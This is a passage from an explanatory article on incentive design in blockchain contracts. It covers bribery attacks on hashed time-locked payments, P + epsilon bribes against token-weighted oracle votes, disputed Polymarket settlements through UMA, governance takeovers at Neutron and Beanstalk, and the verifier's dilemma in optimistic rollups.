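where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest producer's share. If the ordinary fee is \$1, Ana offers \$1.20 and the smallest producer makes 1% of blocks, a bribe of just over \$21 is enough.

*MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2020) derives this bound and proves that ignoring Ana is then the only subgame perfect equilibrium among the producers. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the deadline, so giving Ana more time doesn't help her. She can prevent the attack by offering a fee of about $s_{\min}$ times the whole payment, or 1% here. The paper calculates that a bribe of about \$2 could have captured more than \$25,000 in one real Lightning channel.

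The result requires every producer to look ahead to the deadline. A short-sighted producer who takes the best fee available now will include Ana's claim, and one such block is enough to defeat Ben. A longer deadline therefore does protect Ana when some producers are short-sighted. If they make 10% of the blocks and the deadline is 100 blocks away, Ben's chance of success is about 1 in 34,000.

### Letting the producer punish the bribe

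Tsabary and colleagues' repair, MAD-HTLC (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction), lets producers take more than Ben offers them. Suppose the payment is 100 and Ben adds collateral of 10. Ben also has his own secret, which he must reveal to get a refund of the payment. Anyone who knows both secrets can take all the money. If Ana claims honestly, she gets 100 and Ben later gets his 10 back without revealing his secret. But if he asks for a refund after she has published her secret, both secrets are public, and a producer can take the whole 110.

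The threat relies on the producer and Ben acting separately. Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues (2023) point out in *He-HTLC* that the two can do better together. Under honest play, Ben gets 10 and the producer gets only fees. If the producer instead offers Ben 15 for his secret, Ben gains 5, the producer keeps 95 and Ana gets nothing. Wadhwa and colleagues call this reverse bribery and describe how a producer and a payer who don't trust each other could carry it out with trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs.

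In He-HTLC, their own design, anyone who has both secrets can take only the collateral of 10, and the contract burns the 100. Ben and the producer together therefore get no more than Ben would have got honestly. Ben could still use the original bribe and pay producers to let his refund through. He-HTLC makes this expensive by adding a waiting period between when he reveals his secret and when he gets the money. The producer of each block in that period could take the 10, so Ben has to pay each of them roughly that much not to. Cheating gains him at most 100, so a wait of about ten blocks makes it unprofitable. With a longer wait, less collateral is enough.

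Awathare (2025), in *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack*, argues that producers can also exploit He-HTLC without Ana's or Ben's help. They ignore Ana's claim until the deadline passes and Ben reveals his secret to get a refund. One of them then takes the collateral and shares it with the others. The attack works only if Ben requests a refund when producers already have Ana's secret. He has good reason not to if he has seen her claim, so the attack is more plausible if she sent it to producers privately. Awathare's alternative removes the reward for outsiders. Ana and Ben both post collateral, and if Ben bribes producers to suppress Ana's claim, she can reveal a second secret that burns the payment.

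### Evidence from live blockchains

None of these papers reports an actual theft by censorship bribe or Stackelberg attack. The \$2 bribe was calculated from the terms of a real channel, and the attacks on escrows and auctions exist only as proofs and examples.

Tsabary and colleagues ran a small test on Ethereum. They deployed a MAD-HTLC and published both secrets in transactions with fees too low for any producer to include them. Anyone watching could have taken the money, but for a while nobody did, because nobody was looking for this particular opportunity. When the researchers then sent their own transaction using both secrets to claim the deposit, somebody else, probably a bot, immediately copied it, offered a slightly higher fee and got the money first.

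In 2020, Tsabary and colleagues knew of no Bitcoin producers who optimised in this way. The standard software didn't keep transactions whose time lock hadn't expired, so a producer running it wouldn't have seen Ben's bribe in advance. The programmers chose this behaviour, and the network's rules didn't require it. About 150 lines of code were enough to make the software accept bribes.

Producers look for income beyond ordinary fees. Wadhwa and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2021, miners with 99.9% of Ethereum's computing power had joined private services for selling access to their blocks. This makes reverse bribery more plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

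### Commitments that help the participants

Binding contracts can also make honest cooperation possible. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) studies players who commit to a reaction function, a rule that sets a player's action based on what the others do. Because the rule depends only on the others' actions, a contract doesn't have to read anyone else's code. Each player deploys a rule and a deposit, and a coordinating contract searches for a set of actions that fits all the rules, then transfers the money.

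In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without commitments, defecting is a dominant strategy, so both get 1. If each player instead commits to cooperate exactly when the other does, either both cooperate or both defect, and the model assumes that they end up with the outcome they both prefer. A player who switches to always defecting gets 1 instead of 2, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once. Following the rule also guarantees a player at least 1.

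The same idea can be used to fund something that benefits a whole group. Suppose four neighbours have 10 each, and each unit invested returns 0.5 to every neighbour. If everyone invests 10, each gains 10. But a neighbour who invests nothing while the others invest 10 gains 15. Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each neighbour commit to investing the average of the others' investments, rounded down. If all four do so, investing 10 each is an equilibrium. If one insists on investing nothing, each of the other three faces an average of 10, 10 and 0, which rounds down to 6. The average of 6, 6 and 0 is then 4, and their investments continue falling to 2, 1 and finally 0, so the free rider gains nothing.

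Flexible commitments can also support bad outcomes. With two players, any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee alone can occur in equilibrium. With four or more players, or three who each have at least three actions, any outcome can occur in equilibrium, however bad it is. Gudmundsson and Hougaard therefore focus on safe and simple rules, but nothing on a blockchain forces people to choose them. Cooperation can also harm people outside the agreement, as it did the block producer in Ana's lottery.

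A contract can also help when a game has several equilibria and the players don't know which one to expect. Aronoff and Townsend (2026), in *A Smart-Contract to Resolve Multiple Equilibrium in an Intermediated Repo Trade*, study repos, in which one party sells a security and agrees to buy it back later, much like taking out a secured loan. Two dealers stand between the lender and the borrower and split the difference between the two clients' interest rates. In the paper's example, the borrower pays either 12 or 8 and the lender receives 6, so each dealer earns either 3 or 1. If both outcomes are equally likely, a dealer expects to earn 2, which is less than the 2.5 it costs to tie up the necessary capital. The dealers therefore don't trade, although one of the equilibria would be profitable for both.

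In Aronoff and Townsend's contract, each dealer reports its client's terms and its own minimum profit. The contract discards every trade that gives either dealer less than its minimum, then executes the remaining trade with the highest joint profit. In the example, it picks the trade at 12 and 6. Reporting the client's terms truthfully is a dominant strategy for the dealers if they don't collude with their clients.

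A side contract could make that collusion enforceable. Suppose the lender's dealer reports that its client wants 7 instead of 6. The contract then splits 5 between the dealers, so each gets 2.5, which still covers the cost of capital. The lender receives 1 more than it needed and can pay 0.75 of this to its dealer through a second contract. The lender ends up 0.25 better off, its dealer earns 3.25 instead of 3, and the other dealer loses 0.5.

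## Token-weighted votes on facts and on the contract itself

Schwartzbach's escrow needs an arbiter who is right more than half the time. A contract can instead put the question to a vote among token holders. Many contracts also let token holders vote to change the code or move the money. Usually one token carries one vote, so anyone who can buy or borrow enough tokens, or bribe enough of their holders, can decide the result.

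### Paying voters who side with the majority

Suppose Ben has sold Ana insurance against a late flight. A contract holds 5,000 of Ben's money and pays it to Ana if the flight was late. In this example, it was. To decide whether the flight was late, the contract polls 99 voters and pays 10 to everyone who votes with the majority. Real systems also make voters lock up tokens and take some from those who vote with the minority. The table shows what Carla, one of the voters, earns.

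| | Most others vote "late" | Most others vote "on time" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carla votes "late" (true) | 10 | 0 |
| Carla votes "on time" (false) | 0 | 10 |

Carla does best by telling the truth if she expects the others to tell it, and by lying if she expects them to lie. Everyone telling the truth and everyone lying are therefore both equilibria, and they pay the same. Honest voting is incentive compatible only in a weak sense, because it is a best response when others are honest but not a dominant strategy.

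Designers expect voters to settle on the truth because it is a focal point, an answer that people pick because they expect others to pick it. It is also called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. All 99 voters can look up the flight without talking to each other, and no particular lie stands out in the same way. This is plausible for a flight time but less plausible for whether a truce is "permanent", because the voters then have to guess how others will read the word. They may look for some other signal, such as what the largest voter has announced.

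### A bribe that may cost nothing

Ben would rather keep his 5,000. He sets up a second contract that promises 11 to everyone who votes "on time", but only if "late" wins. Buterin (2015) credits this idea to Andrew Miller in *The P + epsilon Attack*. $P$ is the ordinary reward, here 10, and epsilon is the small amount Ben adds, here 1.

| | "Late" wins | "On time" wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carla votes "late" (true) | 10 | 0 |
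| Carla votes "on time" (false) | 11 | 10 |

Carla now does better by lying whichever side wins, so lying has become a dominant strategy. (If the other 98 voters split evenly, her vote decides the result and she gets 10 either way.) If every voter lies, "on time" wins, Ben keeps his 5,000, and he owes no bribes.

The bribe is free only if it works. If 50 voters tell the truth and 49 lie, Ben owes the liars 539 and Ana still gets her 5,000. He also has to lock up the 539 beforehand, or voters have no reason to believe him.

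Honest voters can defeat a small bribe if they expect each other to be honest. Suppose each voter would give up 2 to avoid lying. If Carla expects "late" to win, telling the truth is worth 12 to her and lying is worth 11, so honesty is still an equilibrium. Ben would have to promise more than 12 to change that. Buterin points out that Bitcoin mining has the same two equilibria, since miners earn their reward only if they extend the version of the ledger that the others extend. Bitcoin has survived anyway, perhaps because attackers can't be sure that enough miners would take the money. He concedes that votes on facts may survive for the same reason.

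Ana can also respond with a bribe of her own. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that the plain voting game may therefore be "somewhat resistant" to attacks. Suppose Ana promises 11 to everyone who votes "late" if "on time" wins. Every voter now wants to be on the losing side, because losers get 11 and winners get 10. Ben's bribe is no longer free, but neither is Ana's, and the result is close to a coin toss.

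### Appeals, larger deposits and a split token

One reply is to let a later vote decide who deserved the reward in an earlier one. Ben would then have to corrupt the next round too, and every round after it. Buterin finds two flaws in this. If an attacker pays the voters in some distant round regardless of which side wins, everyone expects that round to be corrupt, and so they expect the same of every earlier round. And because money later is worth less than money now, the attacker has to put up a large but finite amount. With a reward of 10 per round and interest of 5% per round, the amount is about 10/0.05 = 200 per voter.

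A deposit of 200 gives the same protection more simply. Under a rule that Buterin attributes to Paul Sztorc, voters in the minority lose more of their deposit the closer the vote is, and lose all of it when the vote is nearly even. Ben now has to promise 211, because a liar who loses gives up the deposit of 200 and the reward of 10. To cover 49 liars he must lock up 10,339, twice what he hopes to save. He still gets it all back if he succeeds, so the rule only stops people who can't raise the money or who fear they might lose. The rule also takes the whole deposit from almost half of the honest voters if they split evenly over an unclear question.

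Voters could also try to collect Ben's bribe without changing the result. If 50 vote "late" and 49 vote "on time", the correct answer, "late", wins and everyone gets paid. But every voter would rather be among the 49. Buterin considers a version in which each voter picks a side at random. He finds that if a voter gains by lying slightly more often, they gain most by always lying, so the arrangement collapses.

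The last reply is to split the token into two versions, one for each answer, if a dispute gets serious enough, and let users choose which version to trust. The prediction market Augur adopted this as its last resort. Voters who sided with Ben would hold the version in which the flight was on time, which few people would buy. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) presents such "subjective" mechanisms as a response to attackers too large for ordinary voting to withstand. They work because people outside the vote make the final choice, and Ben can't bribe all of them. But splitting a token is disruptive, and Ben's 5,000 can't split with it, so the insurance contract still needs a rule for which version to follow.

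### How UMA settles a question

UMA is the best-known voting oracle, and its largest customer is Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events by buying shares. A share pays \$1 if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise. UMA is an "optimistic" oracle, meaning that it accepts an answer unless somebody objects, so most questions never reach a vote. On Polymarket, the process runs like this:

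1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically \$750 according to NexusFi. Since a change reported in The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, only approved accounts may do this.
2. For two hours, anyone may dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. The first dispute restarts the process with a new proposal. A second dispute sends the market's question to a vote.
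4. Holders who have staked (locked up) UMA tokens have 24 hours to submit a hash of their vote and another 24 hours to reveal it, much like bidders in a sealed auction.
5. An answer wins if at least 5 million tokens take part and at least 65% of all staked tokens agree on it. Otherwise the question moves to the next round, and voters can delete it after four such rounds.
6. Voters who chose a losing answer or didn't vote lose 0.1% of their stake, which goes to those who chose the winning one.

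(After the first dispute, UMA's voters still rule on the original proposal, but Polymarket's contracts ignore the ruling, as OpenZeppelin (2026) explains in an audit of the link between the two services.)

The voters have four main options: yes, no, unknown and too early. According to PolymarketGuide's *Voting*, "unknown" pays 50 cents on every share, and "too early" leaves the market open.

The fine for a wrong vote is tiny. In May 2026 a UMA token cost about 51 cents, so someone staking 10,000 tokens, worth \$5,100, would lose \$5.10 by voting for the losing side. With a \$1,000 bet on the outcome, they would gain from voting for the side they bet on if their vote had more than about a 0.5% chance of deciding the result. UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains that the designers set the fine to cancel out the staking rewards of someone who never votes or always votes wrongly. They didn't choose it to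 outweigh a bet or a bribe.

UMA relies on a different deterrent. Its *FAQs* argues that the token would lose most of its value if voters corrupted a result, and that they couldn't sell in time because their stakes are locked for a week. A large holder with 2 million tokens, worth about \$1 million, would lose roughly \$800,000 if the price fell by 80%.

A small holder has much less reason to vote honestly. The person with 10,000 tokens would lose \$4,080 in the same crash, but if their vote has one chance in a thousand of deciding the result, the expected loss from voting dishonestly is only about \$4. Newman (2023) makes this argument about Bitcoin miners in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*. Each small miner bears little of the damage from an attack and hardly affects whether it succeeds, so bribing many small miners can cost far less than the damage they suffer together.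 The same reasoning suggests that spreading UMA's tokens more widely would make the votes cheaper to bribe.

The token's price also has to fall for the deterrent to work. If voters declared that the losing team had won the World Cup, holders would probably rush to sell. A doubtful ruling on an ambiguous question is less likely to cause a sell-off, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the voters were corrupt or just read the question differently.

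### What control of the vote would cost

The cost of control is the cost of buying, borrowing or bribing enough votes to decide an outcome. UMA's *FAQs* says that an attacker would need 65% of all UMA tokens, but the same page sets the threshold at 65% of staked tokens, which can be far fewer. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ*, about 18 to 20 million tokens took part in an average vote before the 2023 upgrade. The table assumes 20 million staked tokens, a total supply of 90 million and a price of 51 cents. That supply and price match the token's market value of about \$46 million in May 2026.

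| Way of gaining control | Tokens (millions) | Cost (\$ millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy 65% of all tokens | 58.5 | 29.8 |
| Buy unstaked tokens and stake them until they make up 65% of the stake | 37.1 | 18.9 |
| Buy 65% of the stake from current voters | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| Buy just over 35% of the stake from current voters, enough to block any result | 7.0 | 3.6 |

Buying this many tokens would push the price up, so the real purchase would cost more. But the buyer still owns the tokens afterwards and loses only as much as their price falls. An existing large holder doesn't have to buy them.

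According to an older page of UMA's documentation, the system is safe only if 51% of the tokens cost more than the profit from corrupting the vote, measured by the collateral in the contracts that depend on it. The page suggests charging those contracts fees and using the money to buy UMA tokens, which would raise their price. By mid-2026, some individual Polymarket markets had trading volumes several times the total value of all UMA tokens. Volume overstates the possible profit, because the same dollar is counted each time a share changes hands, and an attacker can win only from people who hold the opposite bet. Still, nothing makes the token's value rise with the amount that depends on its votes.

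### Disputed bets on Polymarket

In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet about \$7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump by the end of the month. No agreement had been reached, but the market settled on "yes". According to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, this happened because a large UMA holder cast many "yes" votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

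A much larger dispute that July was over a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit, which had \$242 million in trading volume. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that an initial "yes" became a final "no" after nine days. Critics accused large UMA holders of ignoring news reports that called the outfit a suit. But UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't one, so voters who followed precedent would also have chosen "no".

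A market on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026 shows how quickly voters can change their minds. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, puts the bets at about \$12 million. Trump had told reporters that the two had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On March 29 a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "yes" on the chat service Discord, and the market's odds of "yes" climbed to 96.5% without any news. Polymarket then declared that credible reports didn't agree that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled on "no".

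UMA hides votes until the reveal phase so that voters can't copy each other, but it can't stop them from announcing their votes. Since trading continues during the vote, an influential voter can also profit without changing the result. Someone who bought 100,000 "yes" shares at 50 cents, announced a "yes" vote and sold at 96 cents would make \$46,000 even if "no" won. Devor doesn't accuse this voter of doing so.

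In the next case, the facts weren't in doubt. Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, 2026, and disclosed the sale on June 1. Polymarket traders had bet on whether it would sell any by May 31. The Defiant (2026) reports trading volume of more than \$60 million and two challenges to a proposed "no". On June 1 Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The voters upheld "no", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. One trader argued that the voters had to follow the platform's rules. Even if that is right, people who had bet correctly on what the company would do lost their money because of a note added after the deadline.

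The US war with Iran drew still larger bets. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) describes a disputed settlement in April, after more than \$170 million had been bet on a ceasefire. In June the two governments announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but a \$345 million market required a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's \$345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the market was still in dispute on June 15 and that nine token holders had half of the voting power.

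### Voters with bets of their own

Devor checked a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the same question, and in every case the vote matched the bet. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts but found a voter with a direct financial stake in only about one dispute in five. That share is far lower than Devor's 36 in 50, probably because the two analyses cover different periods or define a stake differently. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

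Matching votes and bets don't prove that the bets changed the votes. Someone who believes that Trump and Xi didn't speak will bet on "no" and vote "no". UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If he is right, no bettor lost money because of those votes. But his claim covers only the votes themselves, and in the Trump–Xi market an announcement moved the odds before anyone had revealed a vote.

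A voter known as Scout, whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, openly defended voting on questions one has bet on. In Scout's view, the choice is between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". The argument has some merit, because the fines and rewards are too small to pay anyone for an afternoon of reading about shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. A bet gives voters a reason to do that reading, but also a reason to ignore what they find.

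Polymarket defends the process by saying that voters must stake tokens and lose some for wrong votes, which it calls a strong disincentive, but a 0.1% fine is hardly that. The company also says that only 0.21% of its markets triggered a vote over 12 months. This is reassuring for someone with many small bets on clear questions, but the figure is a share of markets rather than money, and the disputed markets include some very large ones. Disputes are also becoming more common. UMA held 354 votes for Polymarket in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" and promised fixes. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

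Polymarket does not always accept the vote. In 2024 UMA's voters found too little evidence that Barron Trump had helped launch a token, and Polymarket publicly questioned the result, according to DL News' *Polymarket slams vote on Barron Trump, DJT token*. Devor describes a case in which Polymarket refunded traders after saying that UMA had got the answer wrong. OpenZeppelin's 2026 audit shows that the contracts now leave much to trusted people: UMA's staff open each request, an approved resolver has to settle it, and Polymarket's administrators can decide a market themselves.

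Polymarket's clarifications may influence the vote even more than these formal powers do. If every voter expects the others to follow the company's note, following it is an equilibrium even if the note is wrong. Polymarket's rival Kalshi settles all of its own markets without a token vote. Its customers have to trust the company, but they know whom to sue if they dispute a settlement.

### Votes that control the money

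Token holders can use the same kind of vote to replace a contract's code or spend the money it holds. There is no true answer for them to agree on, and UMA doesn't fine voters for being in the minority on such questions. The attack is also simpler, because an attacker can pass a proposal that sends the money to their own account instead of betting on a false answer.

Neutron, a blockchain connected to the larger Cosmos Hub, went into maintenance mode in June 2026. That September, someone bought \$20,200 worth of its governance token, NTRN, and passed a vote that gave them control of two applications, Astroport and Drop. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* puts the assets in the applications' contracts at \$9.5 million, about 470 times the cost of the tokens. The attacker moved \$1.8 million to Ethereum before Neutron's operators paused the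 chain.

The \$20,200 would have been a bargain even if the tokens had become worthless the next day. NTRN's price depended on what buyers thought they could earn from a chain that was winding down. Most of the \$9.5 million belonged to other people who had deposited it in the applications, so it did little to support the token's price. As a project declines, its token can lose nearly all its value while deposits stay in place, so the cost of control can fall much faster than the value controlled.

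Low turnout makes control even cheaper. Suppose a project has 100 million tokens worth \$0.10 each, and its contracts hold \$3 million. Buying a majority of all tokens would cost at least \$5 million, more than the contracts hold. But if holders of only 2 million tokens ever vote, an attacker needs slightly more than 2 million, which cost about \$200,000. Most holders have good reason not to vote, because someone with \$100 in tokens can lose at most \$100, and reading every proposal takes hours.

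A quorum, the minimum number of votes needed for a valid result, only partly solves this. Suppose the quorum in the example is 5 million votes. If the 2 million regular voters oppose the attacker's proposal, their votes count towards the quorum, and the attacker can win with 3 million tokens, or \$300,000. If they don't vote, the attacker needs 5 million tokens, or \$500,000. Voting against the proposal therefore makes the attack cheaper, unless enough people vote to defeat it. Requiring a minimum number of votes in favour avoids this problem. However, raising either threshold high enough to stop a rich attacker could also stop the project from ever fixing a fault in its code.

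### Borrowed votes

The attack on Beanstalk, a project that issued a dollar-linked token, was far larger: it was the \$181 million flash-loan theft mentioned above. Beanstalk's emergency rule allowed a two-thirds majority to carry out any proposal that was at least a day old. In April 2022 the attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's deposits, waited a day, and then borrowed about \$1 billion in flash loans. Depositing the borrowed money immediately gave the attacker more than two thirds of the votes. The attacker passed the proposal, took the deposits and repaid the loans, all in one transaction, and kept less than half of what the project lost.

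Beanstalk's one-day delay came too early. Depositors could read the proposal during that day, but the attacker had almost no votes then and the proposal seemed to have no chance of passing. The attacker later acquired the votes and took the money before depositors could react. Counting only votes held since before the proposal would have stopped this attack, because a flash loan must be repaid in the same transaction. That rule would not have stopped Neutron's attacker, who bought the tokens outright and could have bought them earlier.

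UMA once had a related weakness. It recorded voters' balances at the start of the reveal phase, so someone could have borrowed tokens just for that moment. An early OpenZeppelin audit describes the change UMA made to prevent this. Voters now have to stake their tokens before they vote, and the week-long lock rules out flash loans. Someone could still borrow tokens for a week or more, but would have to pay interest and put up collateral.

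In both governance attacks, the attacker won a vote under the rules as written, so both were incentive failures. If a contract had let a stranger use an administrator's powers without a vote, the fault would have been a permissions error, and a quorum or waiting period would not have helped.

### Delays, vetoes and stopping the chain

A delay between the vote and its execution limits the loss by giving depositors time to withdraw, but an attacker can still profit if enough depositors aren't paying attention. If Neutron's depositors had been given a week after the vote and had withdrawn 90% of the \$9.5 million, the remaining \$950,000 would still have been 47 times what the attacker spent. Neutron did give people time to vote, at least earlier in the year. ValidatorInfo's *Neutron Governance Portal* lists proposals from April 2026 with seven-day voting periods. If the September vote ran as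 long, the remaining holders had a week to outvote \$20,200 worth of tokens.

UMA fines stakers who don't vote, which should raise turnout. Its *FAQs* says that stakers lose 0.1% for missing even a governance vote, where they lose nothing for voting the wrong way. But a staker can avoid the fine by copying a well-known voter without reading the proposal. Copied votes increase the number that an attacker must beat, and they also give more influence to the voter being copied.

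A veto is more reliable against an obvious theft. A project can let a small committee cancel proposals before they take effect, so an attacker has to win the vote and corrupt the committee. Token holders then have to trust the committee not to block changes merely because it dislikes them. UMA instead has an emergency route that lets someone post a bond and submit a proposal that bypasses the normal vote. This route is meant for a breakdown of the voting system, but it also gives an attacker a second process to search for weaknesses.

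At Neutron, the veto came from people outside the vote. After Neutron's chain stopped, the validators of Cosmos Hub halted their own network for about 24 hours. During the halt, they moved about 1.73 million ATOM, Cosmos Hub's currency, from the attacker's wallet to one controlled jointly by several validator companies. They did this even though the attacker's purchase and the vote had both been valid under Neutron's rules. The intervention probably saved most of the money, but the halt prevented every other Cosmos Hub user from making payments for a day. The transfer also showed that the validators can take tokens out of an account without its owner's signature when enough of them agree.

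### Evidence on vote buying

Neutron's attacker bought votes by buying tokens. It can be cheaper to pay holders for their votes and let them keep their tokens, and some projects do this openly. On Votium, projects pay holders of the CVX token to direct the exchange Curve's rewards to the projects' own pools. Nobody treats this as theft, and the payments show that many holders will sell their votes if the price is high enough and the sale carries no stigma.

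Secret payments for a false answer would be harder to detect than the bets that voters held on Polymarket, which give the same incentive as a bribe but leave a public record. A voter who is paid privately and never opens a Polymarket account would not appear in either newspaper's count. The P + epsilon bribe would be even harder to trace afterwards, because there is no payment to find if it succeeds. But the offer has to reach the voters, so at least some of them would know about it.

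## Duties left to volunteers: challenging false claims and liquidating loans

A contract does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction, so many contracts are safe only if someone acts in time. UMA accepts any answer that nobody disputes within two hours, and a lending contract can't sell a borrower's collateral unless somebody calls it. As in token votes with low turnout, everybody benefits when the work gets done, but each person would rather leave it to somebody else. Contracts therefore offer a reward, and it has to keep someone watching even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

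### One claimant and one checker

Suppose Ben posts a claim to a contract and Carla can check it at a cost of $c$. If she catches a false claim, Ben loses his deposit $D$ and she gets a reward $R$. If the contract accepts a false claim, Ben gains $G$.

| | Ben's claim is true | Ben's claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carla checks | Carla $-c$, Ben 0 | Carla $R-c$, Ben $-D$ |
| Carla doesn't check | Carla 0, Ben 0 | Carla 0, Ben $G$ |

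If Carla always checks, Ben never cheats. But then her checks earn nothing, so she stops, and Ben starts cheating. This is the verifier's dilemma. The only equilibrium is one in which both act at random. Carla is willing to do so only if checking earns her exactly as much as not checking, and the same goes for Ben's choice between honesty and fraud. If he cheats with probability $p$ and she checks with probability $q$,

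$$pR - c = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p = \frac{c}{R}, \qquad (1-q)G - qD = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q = \frac{G}{G+D}.$$

Ben's deposit doesn't appear in the formula for how often he cheats. If the designer raises the deposit and keeps Carla's reward the same, Ben cheats as often as before and Carla checks less often. In the table, a check costs \$1 and a successful fraud gains \$1 billion.

| Deposit | Carla's reward | Ben cheats | Carla checks | Fraud succeeds |
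| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| \$1 million | \$1 million | 1 claim in 1 million | 99.9% | 1 claim in 1 billion |
| \$1 million | \$10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 10 million |
| \$10 million | \$10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 1 in 1 million |
| \$10 million | \$10 million | 1 in 10 million | 99.0% | 1 in 1 billion |

A larger deposit therefore reduces fraud only if it raises the checker's reward. Even when Carla gets the whole deposit, a larger deposit mostly reduces failed attempts, because fraud succeeds with probability $c/(G+D)$, which hardly changes while $D$ is small compared with $G$.

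These figures assume that Ben and Carla are different people, know each other's payoffs, care only about money and choose without seeing what the other does. They also assume that a check never misses a false claim. Even then, the equilibrium is weak because its security margin is zero, meaning that neither of them loses anything by behaving differently.

In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) give the checker a stake $L$, which she loses if she fails to catch a fraud. The party making the claim then cheats with probability $c/(R+L)$, where $c$ is the cost of checking and $R$ is the reward for catching a fraud. In *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, Landis (2023) finds in a related model that a checker with little or no stake would hardly ever check.

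In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, adding checkers doesn't raise the chance that at least one person checks. It stays at $G/(G+D)$ because each checker relies on the others. In their example, a check costs \$1, the deposit ($D$) is \$1 million, the stake is \$100,000 and \$1 billion ($G$) could be stolen. A lone checker checks 99.9% of the time. With twelve, each checks about 44% of the time, and false claims are nearly six times as common because the checkers have to share the reward. Extra checkers help mainly when some are absent. If two of the twelve go offline, the chance that nobody checks rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%, whereas if a lone checker goes offline, nobody is left to check.

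### Rollups that accept claims unless someone objects

An optimistic rollup executes transactions outside Ethereum and regularly posts a claim about the results to a contract there. Ethereum doesn't repeat the calculation. If nobody challenges the claim in time, the contract accepts it and lets users withdraw money accordingly. In principle, one honest challenger is enough to stop a false claim. In a dispute, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation, which Ethereum executes to see who is right.

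Most large rollups allow about seven days to challenge a claim, though checking one takes less time. The 2025 paper *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* explains that the long period gives challengers time to get their transactions into Ethereum's blocks if an attacker tries to keep them out. The period on Arbitrum One, a large rollup, is 6.4 days, according to Arbitrum's glossary.

A long run of unchallenged claims is weak evidence that anyone is checking. Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, points out that a checker who finds nothing wrong has almost nothing to post, so it is hard to tell whether they were diligent or lazy. A broken dispute system can also go unnoticed while no claims are challenged. L2BEAT, a site that assesses rollups, describes a rollup whose dispute program was older than the network's latest upgrade and couldn't resolve any dispute correctly. The rollup's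 users depended entirely on approved proposers and challengers.

Bankless' *Arbitrum's BoLD Journey Forward* reports that Arbitrum One opened challenges to everyone in February 2025. Anyone can now run a program that checks its claims, but Arbitrum says the protocol doesn't pay people to do so, arguing that honest users have their own money to protect. Users as a group do have that incentive, but for someone with \$10,000 on the rollup, checking saves that money only if nobody else would have caught the fraud.

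### When a cheat can win back the deposit

The one-checker game assumed that Ben and Carla were different people. On a ledger, Ben can open a second account, challenge his own false claim and collect the reward. Lee (2025) calculates in *Hollow Victory* that if the winner gets a share $\alpha$ of the deposit, Ben loses only $(1-\alpha)D$. If the winner gets the whole deposit, Ben loses only fees. Burning half of the deposit would make him lose that half, but it would also halve the honest checker's reward.

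If several people have challenged Ben, he doesn't need a second account. He can sell one of them the right to finish first and claim the reward. Suppose the reward is 100 and five challengers value it at amounts spread evenly between 90 and 100. In a second-price auction, the winner pays Ben about 96.7 on average, so Ben recovers nearly everything and the winner keeps a surplus of about 1.7. Lee concludes that challengers will join if the winner's surplus covers the cost of taking part. But a challenger who doesn't yet know who will win has only a one in five chance of getting that surplus, so the cost would have to be below about 0.33.

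OP Mainnet, another large rollup, doesn't stop cheats from winning back their stakes. L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet* puts the stake for a new claim at 0.08 ETH, or about \$200 at \$2,560 per ether. Each further move in a dispute requires a larger stake, and the stakes total about 691 ETH if the dispute reaches the last possible move. Winners take the losers' entire stakes, so one person can play both sides at no cost. Arbitrum guarantees the winner only 1% of the confiscated deposit, according to Lee, although its token holders can award more.

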